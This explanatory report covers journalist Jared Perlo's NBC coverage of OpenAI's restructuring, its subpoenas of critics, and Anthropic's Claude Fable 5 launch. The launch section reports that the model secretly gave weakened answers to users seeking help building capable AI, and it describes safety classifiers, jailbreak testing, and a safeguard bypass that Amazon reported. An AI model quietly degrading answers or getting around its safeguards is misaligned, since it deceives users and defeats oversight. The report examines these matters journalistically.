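# Jared Perlo's NBC News reporting on frontier AI companies

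## Who is Jared Perlo, and how did he come to cover AI companies for NBC News?

Jared Perlo is a journalist who has covered artificial intelligence for NBC News. He came to the job from policy research, first on health and labor markets and later on AI. His beat is the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. He has covered OpenAI's restructuring, its dealings with its critics, and Anthropic's releases of new models. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains reporters and pays for their placements in newsrooms, paid the journalist who wrote an NBC story about OpenAI, and OpenAI objected to the funding.

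The restructuring relies on a legal form called the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that can sell shares and pay dividends like any other. Directors of an ordinary corporation answer mainly to the shareholders' financial interest, but those of a public benefit corporation must balance that interest against a public purpose stated in the company's charter. They largely decide how much weight the purpose gets, so the form by itself guarantees rather little. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in October 2025.

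This account relies on what other outlets, company documents and official records report about Perlo's articles, not on the articles themselves.

### From public health to AI policy

Perlo's early work was mostly about health. He studied History and Science at Harvard, with a secondary field in global health and health policy. According to Harvard's *Jared Perlo*, a short profile from about the time he left for a scholarship at Cambridge, his student research covered how nonprofits in Paris addressed homelessness, how African Americans at Tuskegee University in Alabama saw eugenics, and how HIV/AIDS was treated in Chennai, India. He presented the Chennai results at the 2018 International AIDS Conference. He has a master's degree in the history and philosophy of science and medicine from Cambridge and another in economics from the Barcelona School of Economics.

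In 2022 Perlo joined the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research center at MIT best known for testing anti-poverty programs with randomized trials. According to his J-PAL staff page, he was a policy associate for health and labor markets. He had already worked at the Global Fund, which finances programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and on COVID vaccination in Boston.

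Perlo's turn to AI appears in *Jared Perlo*, his undated contributor page at Tech Policy Press, a site that publishes analysis of technology policy. The page adds technology policy to his subjects at J-PAL and lists two AI posts. He is a senior policy analyst at the French Center for AI Security (CeSIA), which his own research paper calls the French Center for AI Safety because the French word *sécurité* covers both "safety" and "security". He is also a Winter Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization that studies how governments and companies should manage AI. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, fellows spend three months on a supervised research project in AI governance. The program takes both people early in their careers and established professionals new to the field.

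None of these biographies includes a newsroom job, and the closest thing to one is the contributor page itself. Perlo came to the AI beat as a policy specialist who had to learn reporting, the reverse of the usual order.

### What he argued about AI before he reported on it

The fullest statement of Perlo's own views is a September 2025 research paper on which he is the first author. His co-authors were Alexander Robey of Carnegie Mellon, Fazl Barez of Oxford, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute. Perlo thanks GovAI and CeSIA for making the project possible, so it probably grew out of his fellowship. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted a version with a blunter title and without Floridi as an author. That version, *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, makes the same three-part case in its abstract.

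"Embodied AI" means AI systems that sense and act in the physical world, such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and humanoid machines that might one day help in a care home. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover what such systems could do once they move freely among people and keep learning. They sort the risks into four kinds.

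- Physical risks include both attacks and accidents. Researchers have already shown that robots run by language models inherit the models' weakness to "jailbreaking", where a user talks the system past its safety limits. With a robot, the result could be a deliberate collision with a person.
- Informational risks come from machines that carry cameras and microphones through homes and public places, and that can pass on false information while they fold the laundry.
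- Economic risks start with lost jobs. Perlo and his co-authors also worry that whoever owns the robots will gain wealth and power over whoever has to rent them.
- Social risks range from discrimination to romantic attachment, and include plain confusion over blame. If an autonomous robot surgeon removes a healthy organ, who pays?

They then compare these risks with the law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. They like some of it, such as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a company stand in for the driver and take on legal liability while a car drives itself. But a home-care robot has no driver to replace, and no comparable body of traffic law applies to it. They find a significant lack of any framework for job losses, inequality and the concentration of power. They also complain that EU rules contradict each other, because the Machinery Regulation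 requires companies to keep data on safety decisions for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months. That example is weaker than they make it sound, because a company that kept the data for a year would satisfy both.

To address these gaps, the paper recommends that governments fund safety research on embodied AI and require systems to pass safety evaluations before deployment. Industry bodies should write new standards, including one for "black boxes" that record what a robot sensed in the minutes before an accident. Legislators should settle who is liable when a fully autonomous machine hurts someone, and draft help now for workers who may be displaced.

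The most telling passage for a reader of Perlo's later journalism answers the objection that regulators may not need to step in because customers will prefer safe robots, much as Apple has made privacy a selling point. Perlo and his colleagues grant that this could happen, but they expect companies to race each other and think the money at stake will probably lead those companies to minimize government oversight "at the expense of product safety". They base this forecast on an analogy with the rest of the AI industry, not on data about robot makers.

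So Perlo came to the beat with a published view that commercial incentives work against safety oversight. But the paper also concedes that good policy does not always mean more regulation, gives industry a large part in setting standards, and bases its certification scheme partly on the safety frameworks that leading AI companies wrote for themselves, so it would be a stretch to call it hostile to the industry. Its subject, robots and liability law, has little to do with his later reporting on who controls OpenAI. The paper is decent evidence of what he knew and what he was inclined to worry about, but no evidence of how he handles a news story.

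### How the Tarbell fellowship works

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center in 2022 and is its executive director. Its main program is a twelve-month fellowship that funds placements for reporters who know something about AI at newsrooms that might not otherwise pay for them. The terms below are for the 2025 intake, when NBC News was a host, unless a later year is given.

Applications closed on 28 February 2025. Tarbell's ideal candidate wanted a career in journalism and was concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. Newsroom experience was "desirable but not necessary", and many fellows had a background in technology journalism, machine-learning research or AI governance, according to the call reposted by Funds for Individuals, a listings site. Tarbell also wanted people who seek the truth of a story even when it conflicts with what they already believe. It softened its description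 of the ideal candidate for the next intake. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaces concern about risks with "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence".

It is less clear how Tarbell chose among the 2025 applicants, but the procedure for the 2026 intake is public. According to Opportunities for Africans, another listings site, it starts with a form and writing samples, followed by a timed work test of a few hours. After that come an hour-long interview with Tarbell and one to three interviews with possible host newsrooms. If the 2025 round worked in a similar way, NBC would have interviewed its fellow before agreeing to the placement.

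Fellows first spent ten weeks on a remote course in the technical basics of AI, AI governance and journalism, with guest lectures, paired assignments and readings. The course took between 10 and 40 hours a week, though the 2026 version is full-time. They then spent a week in San Francisco for a summit of talks, workshops and networking. Tarbell paid for their travel and accommodation.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, has often spoken with reporters. In a comment on one of the Tarbell center's fundraising appeals, he wrote that its fellows were often less experienced than their senior colleagues, but that they had read the relevant research paper before calling and made far fewer factual errors. He was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time, so he was not a neutral source.

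After the summit, the fellow spent nine months in the host newsroom, from September 2025 to May 2026. The 2025 class had 16 fellows, up from seven the year before. Other host outlets included Bloomberg, *The Guardian*, *Time* and the *Los Angeles Times*.

The call for the 2025 intake listed a stipend of $50,000, or about $5,600 a month over the nine-month placement. There is some doubt about that figure because the Tarbell Center's fundraising appeal, already running when the placements began in September 2025, gave the amount as "up to $70,000". Perhaps fellows in expensive cities got more. The higher sums that now circulate are for the following year's program, which began in June 2026. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship* (2025), a job advertisement from November 2025, lists $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows and $90,000 to $110,000 for those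 with more than five years of relevant experience.

Once in the newsroom, the fellow answers to the host's editors, according to people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, the owner of The Verge. They spoke to Tani (2025) for the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, but none would discuss the matter on the record. Crosson told Tani that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." A rule that gives funders no say in what reporters cover or how is usually called an editorial firewall.

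All of these people have a stake in the arrangement, so their word alone is weak evidence. But the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which attacks the program, describes the daily work the same way. Fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everything else the host publishes. Neither article offers a case in which Tarbell assigned, changed or stopped a story. The center does control the training, the pay and at least part of the choice of fellows. The complaints about its donors, who include the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about risks from advanced AI, amount to complaints about that control.

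### The fellow at NBC

NBC took on its Tarbell fellow in about September 2025. The Washington Examiner points out that the network announced major layoffs a month later, reportedly for budget reasons, and that the fellow's salary came from outside NBC. The arrangement would appeal to a newsroom because it adds a reporter on a technical beat at little cost.

Perlo was very likely that fellow, but the public evidence outside NBC is indirect. Tarbell's notices for the 2026 intake list NBC News as a host from the year before but don't name the fellow. The Washington Examiner and Tani also leave out the name, identifying the fellow only by a story about OpenAI's legal moves against nonprofit critics. The case for Perlo is that he had the AI governance background Tarbell was looking for and no previous newsroom job, and that he appeared on NBC's AI beat while the newsroom was hosting a fellow.

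His current position is less clear. The 2025 placements were due to end in May 2026, but a headline index credits him with an NBC story in June. He may have joined the staff. The Tarbell Center says that, as of September 2025, 42% of the people who had completed the fellowship full-time had gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets. He may instead have had an extension, since Tarbell has paid for some fellows to stay with their hosts for another twelve months. Or he may have finished a story in May that NBC ran a few weeks later. NBC would pay his salary if he had joined the staff, whereas Tarbell would still be funding him if he were on an extension.

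## What did the reporting on OpenAI's restructuring and its critics bring to light?

According to Futurism, NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company. The nonprofits had opposed or questioned OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. The subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, were part of the lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk. A party to a lawsuit can subpoena people who have no part in the case.

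Futurism doesn't say who wrote the NBC story, but it was probably the network's Tarbell fellow, and so very likely Perlo. OpenAI complained to NBC about the funding, and NBC added a disclosure.

OpenAI announced its restructuring plans, and two state attorneys general published the terms on which they let the final one go ahead. Reporters added an account of how the company dealt with people who objected. That account is hard to understand without knowing what their objections were.

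### From charity to public benefit corporation

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders expected donations to cover the cost. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that computing power soon became too expensive for donations to cover. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

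In 2019, OpenAI's board created a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors and employees could earn. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over making money. Microsoft invested billions on those terms.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's employees backed him, and he soon returned. The company then began to explore structures that would weaken or end the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it announced that a public benefit corporation would run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Under that plan the nonprofit would no longer have had any oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG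 Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had opened a review two months before that announcement, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta was also investigating. State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of their beneficiaries, and Jennings's office pointed out that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May, OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

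Jennings and Bonta finished their reviews in late October. Jennings issued a "statement of no objection", and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the deal, but neither formally approved it. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm beneath it became OpenAI Group Public Benefit Corporation.

The deal left the foundation with about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report with newer figures from the foundation's tax filing. At the end of 2025, the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the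 warrant. Most of the apparent jump from $130 billion to $167 billion comes from counting those rights. The Times said the value had almost certainly risen again in 2026. It still used OpenAI's October 2025 figure for the foundation's percentage stake, which any sales of new shares since then could have reduced.

The foundation can spend very little of this now. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that private foundations pay out 5% of their assets each year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion.

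### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out the conditions, and Jennings obtained much the same ones. The foundation controls the corporation through a special class of shares. As long as it holds them, its board alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. The corporation also needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission or sell the business.

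On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the corporation's board meetings but cannot sit on its board.

OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California. The notice doesn't give him a veto, so to stop a proposed sale he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court.

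The heavy overlap between the foundation's and corporation's boards is probably the weakest part of the arrangement. In January 2026 they shared all but one member, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second foundation director who wasn't also on the corporation's board. If it did no more than that, most of the foundation's directors would still be supervising themselves. They must, however, take annual training on the difference between their two roles, provided by outside lawyers and the corporation's own compliance officer.

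### The need for capital against the duty to the mission

OpenAI's case for restructuring was mostly about money. In a letter of 15 May 2025, its lawyers wrote that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. Musk's AI company, xAI, had raised more than $12 billion. The lawyers said many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it couldn't offer ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new structure. If OpenAI fell behind, they argued, AGI would end up in the hands of companies with no charitable mission.

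The lawyers named none of the investors who declined, so an outsider can't check that claim. If it is true, it explains why OpenAI wanted to offer ordinary shares, but it's less clear why the mission then had to lose its priority over profit. OpenAI went through with the deal even after the attorneys general restored that priority for safety decisions, so investors could evidently accept some priority for the mission.

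The letter is also unfair to the petitioners on one point. It says it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was correct by 15 May, but the petitioners had written on 9 April, when OpenAI still planned to end that control.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, one of the critics, argued that control of OpenAI was itself worth $30 billion or more, because buyers pay extra for a stake that lets them run a company, according to The Markup (2025). In early 2025, the nonprofit's entire stake under the first plan was reportedly going to be worth about that much, so by Weissman's estimate it would have received nothing for its existing claim on the profits.

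The May reversal greatly weakened that argument because the nonprofit would keep control. Critics then asked whether the charity was independent enough to use that control. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a community grant maker, compared OpenAI with the California health insurers that gave up nonprofit status in the 1990s. Their charitable assets went to separately governed foundations. The April petitioners had drawn a similar comparison, and OpenAI's lawyers answered that the health cases depended on a statute about health facilities and that OpenAI's nonprofit wasn't converting into anything. That response addresses the legal precedent but not Bell's worry that the same people govern the charity and the company.

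The other objections were about enforceable duties, and OpenAI's own letter supports the critics. Its lawyers described the old structure as one in which profit always came second to the mission, but wrote that the new corporation's directors would have to balance the two. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group that had campaigned against the first plan, compares what the nonprofit had originally, what OpenAI first proposed, and the final result. The table condenses the main points.

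| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors, can remove them, approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's equity | About 2% | Reportedly 9–19% | 26% |
| Profits above the cap | Go to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap, but the nonprofit gets a warrant |
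| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. It criticized the outcome for not putting the mission first in other areas where it might conflict with profit, such as lobbying. It also found in OpenAI's corporate filings that the foundation's power is limited because shareholders can remove directors as well, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. It raised the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favor speed, because the foundation gets the extra shares only if the company grows tenfold in time.

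Weissman was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did fire Altman, but it had to take him back almost at once, so the episode probably supports Weissman's argument more than it weakens it.

### The subpoenas

By August 2025 OpenAI was sending subpoenas to groups that had made arguments like these. According to Gizmodo, The San Francisco Standard was the first to report on the subpoenas, covering those sent to the three-person AI policy group Encode and at least two others. In October Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote a widely shared post on X about receiving a subpoena at home. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) covered his post for the news site Puck on 14 October.

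NBC showed that there were at least seven subpoenas, some of them to organizations that do little work on AI, though it did not discover the subpoenas itself. A few demands to small AI groups might have been a narrow inquiry, but this many, sent this widely, looked more like a policy toward critics. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), published in The Verge on 20 October, gave the same minimum of seven. Futurism dates NBC's story only to the month, so it isn't clear which outlet reported the number first.

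Field's article identifies seven recipients:

- Encode
- The Midas Project, a one-man watchdog on AI companies
- the San Francisco Foundation
- Ekō
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity
- the Future of Life Institute, the Tarbell Center donor

Tyler Johnston, the only person at The Midas Project, received two 15-page subpoenas, one for the organization and one for him personally. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had funded the group, along with every other source of funding, with dates and amounts, and all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston told Field that the question about Musk was reasonable but easy to answer, since the group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. He said, "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it." The other requests were more serious because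 The Midas Project had helped produce a 50-page report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and a full answer would have given OpenAI those conversations.

Some demands were about legislation. OpenAI asked Encode for everything it had on SB 53, a California AI transparency law that Encode had worked on. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about an earlier safety bill, which the governor had vetoed, and a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

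OpenAI defended the subpoenas as part of its case against Musk. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company was defending itself against a rival who wanted to damage it for financial gain. Encode had filed a brief in that case opposing the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know who was behind it. Kwon added that the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and that Musk could in theory be backing them. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Months before the subpoenas went out, O'Leary had also signed the May letter in which OpenAI accused its "most powerful detractors", including Musk, of having "sponsored a false narrative" about the company.

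Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk's money, but not for OpenAI's request for Encode's communications about SB 53, a state transparency law with no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI had wronged Musk. Kwon replied that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to fit it with other standards, but that doesn't explain the request either. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how even the funding of the nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

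Calvin believes that OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The public evidence isn't enough to establish what the company intended, but the subpoenas caused problems for their recipients whatever the motive. When Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode avoided a large legal bill only because its lawyers worked for free. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, posted that "this doesn't seem great".

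Bell, whose foundation was subpoenaed, told Field that the subpoenas were "a bit of a distraction technique" and that reporters wrote about them instead of who would control the charity's assets. Her complaint applies to NBC's story as much as to The Verge's. She has a point, though the two subjects are hard to separate, since the subpoenaed groups were among those pressing the attorneys general for better terms.

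In August 2025 a judge who had let OpenAI look into Musk's attempt to buy the company said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that by the end of that month a federal magistrate judge had blocked further discovery about the $97.4 billion offer and any part Meta played in it. The order did not address whether the nonprofits had to answer OpenAI's demands, and it isn't clear that any judge ruled on that. OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute on 2 October, about a month after the order. Johnston's lawyers advised that he didn't have to produce everything, and as of October he had avoided doing so.

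### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and first sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of abandoning the charity's purpose for profit. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. Fortune (2025) reported that she also offered an early trial, given the public interest and the harm that an unlawful conversion could do. The case continued despite the attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI, and in January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent it to trial, with Musk seeking $134 billion.

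On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that both of Musk's claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, failed because he filed them too late. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk had himself behaved badly by hiring away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued. The verdict was a complete win for OpenAI against Musk, but it has almost no bearing on whether the nonprofits' own objections were sound.

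Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact for the jury. She said so much evidence supported the jury's answer that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

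## How do safety claims and commercial interests meet in coverage of new models?

On the day a company releases a new model, nearly all the evidence about the model's abilities and safety comes from the company selling it. Reporters therefore have much less to work from than they did when covering OpenAI's restructuring, where they could use court filings, subpoenas and signed agreements.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and a headline index credits Perlo with NBC's story about it. The headline tied the model to technology that had "spooked the government". Editors often write headlines, so the wording is evidence of how NBC presented the story, not of what Perlo wrote. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has nearly the opposite emphasis, leading with the safeguard rather than the danger. That headline is a little misleading,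 because Fable 5 does have the hacking skills, but separate software stops most customers from using them.

### What Anthropic claimed

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Through a program called Project Glasswing, those partners could use it to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in Anthropic's own testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

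Two months later Anthropic said it could offer that level of ability to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two new models are the same underlying system. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, while everyone else got Fable 5, which runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another.

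Anthropic published several test results to support its safety claims. In its own trials, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. The company also offered outsiders a bounty for a "universal jailbreak", a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. An outside partner sent harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defenses, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

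These are good results, but the partner's test used single requests, and a serious attacker would probably spread the work over many. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in brief initial testing. The company thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It says it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

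METR (2026), an independent evaluator, published its own results on launch day. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved. The tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. METR still thought the model was roughly in line with the existing trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results support Anthropic's claim that the model was very capable, but METR did not test whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold.

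### What Anthropic had to sell

Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. These prices were twice those of Opus 4.8 and less than half those of Mythos Preview. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June. After that they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to include it in subscriptions again.

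The announcement was also full of praise from customers. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, and that the same work would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. Anthropic chose which comments to print, and readers cannot check them.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported for Fortune that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. OpenAI had also filed, according to Latent Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers. Anthropic therefore had to impress investors with the model's power while reassuring everyone else about its safety. TechCentral.ie noted in *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* that the company was also calling for an internationally coordinated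 way to slow frontier AI down.

### How three outlets handled the same claims

Axios, Fortune and Semafor all covered the launch on the day, quoting only Anthropic employees, and none reported a test of its own. Fortune and Bloomberg both published their stories at 1 p.m. Eastern, so Anthropic had probably briefed reporters beforehand on condition that they wait until then. Such an arrangement gives reporters time to write but can make it hard to show the material to an outside expert, which may partly explain the lack of outside quotes and testing.

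| | Axios | Nolan, for Fortune | Semafor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is quoted | Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head | Dianne Penn | An unnamed Anthropic spokesperson |
| Price | Double that of Opus | Double that of Opus 4.8 | Below the earlier Mythos, above Anthropic's other models |
| Stock market filing | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Main doubt raised | Harmless requests may go to the weaker model | The same, plus users' past complaints | Whether the safeguards can withstand attackers |
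| UK institute's progress on a jailbreak | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All three made clear that the safety claims were Anthropic's. That is honest, but attribution doesn't show whether a claim is true, and some claims were reported as stronger than the ones Anthropic had made. Axios wrote that, by Anthropic's account, the model beat OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's on "all benchmarks", but Anthropic had written "nearly all" in its announcement. Semafor reported that none of the hackers who tried to bypass the safeguards had succeeded. Anthropic had claimed only that nobody had yet found a *universal* jailbreak, and the UK institute had made a start on one. Reporters could have found that caveat in Anthropic's announcement without consulting an outside expert.

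Semafor asked the most useful question, because the whole case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards withstanding attacks. Nolan's story was the best on the commercial background, but she repeated Anthropic's figure that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. That figure averages over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses or software exploits. A biologist would have had a very different experience, since Anthropic was sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

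Soon afterwards, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its overall index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. In the same tests, Fable 5 ranked only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance.

The three launch stories also did not mention a restriction that angered developers more than anything in the announcement. If a user asked for help building highly capable AI, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a model. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Latent Space. Dean W. Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed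 the policy so that Fable 5 would either refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model, and notify the user in both cases.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics had accused Anthropic of using safety as publicity well before developers found the hidden limits. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Guardian that the company had not substantiated its claims about Mythos. She called the release "a marketing post with purposely vague language that obscures evidence", according to a summary of the article in Claw Times, and suggested that Anthropic might be trying to attract investment without scrutiny. AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei of hype and exaggeration.

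Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a company warning its technology might wipe out humanity is also telling customers how powerful the technology is. This argument applies whether or not the warnings are true. NBC's headline could have the same effect, whatever the intention, because a model related to something that scared the government sounds both dangerous and worth paying for.

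Khlaaf's complaint is somewhat weaker, at least on general ability, because METR and Artificial Analysis have since found the new models to be very capable. These findings are little evidence of how dangerous the models are in a hacker's hands. Serazio's argument is harder to test, since a sincere warning and a cynical one would both advertise the product. There is also some reason to doubt that fear sells. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that airlines found it worse to raise a fear about themselves than to say nothing. But airline passengers' reactions are a poor guide to those of investors or corporate security departments, whom Anthropic most needed to impress in June.

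Amodei's answer was mostly about his motives. In a July 2025 podcast interview, he angrily denied that he was trying to control the AI industry and objected to being called a "doomer". According to Fortune (2025), he said that his father's death had made him impatient for AI's benefits and that the same urgency lay behind his warnings. Penn was more specific about Fable 5, telling Nolan that Anthropic was releasing the model because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

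Neither answer really addresses Serazio's point, because Amodei could mean every word and still be helping sales. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence. It presumably lost revenue by keeping Mythos Preview from most customers for two months and by sending biologists to a cheaper model. The restriction on AI research is less reassuring. Anthropic had a safety reason for it, since it worries about AI systems that build better AI systems, but the restriction also affected possible competitors. The Batch compared the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to write rival programs on Windows. Even if the motive was safety, that doesn't explain why Anthropic hid from users that it had weakened their answers.

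### The models' withdrawal and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control directive that made Anthropic suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 7 p.m. Pacific time, and the next attempt returned an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

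Amazon's security team had found a way around the safeguards and reported it to the White House, according to Spokes.wiki's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), which summarizes a report by the technology site InfoQ. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said he expected the suspension to be temporary. It ended on 1 July, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. In October, Lawfare argued that the government now had a licensing system for AI models in practice, though no law had set one up.

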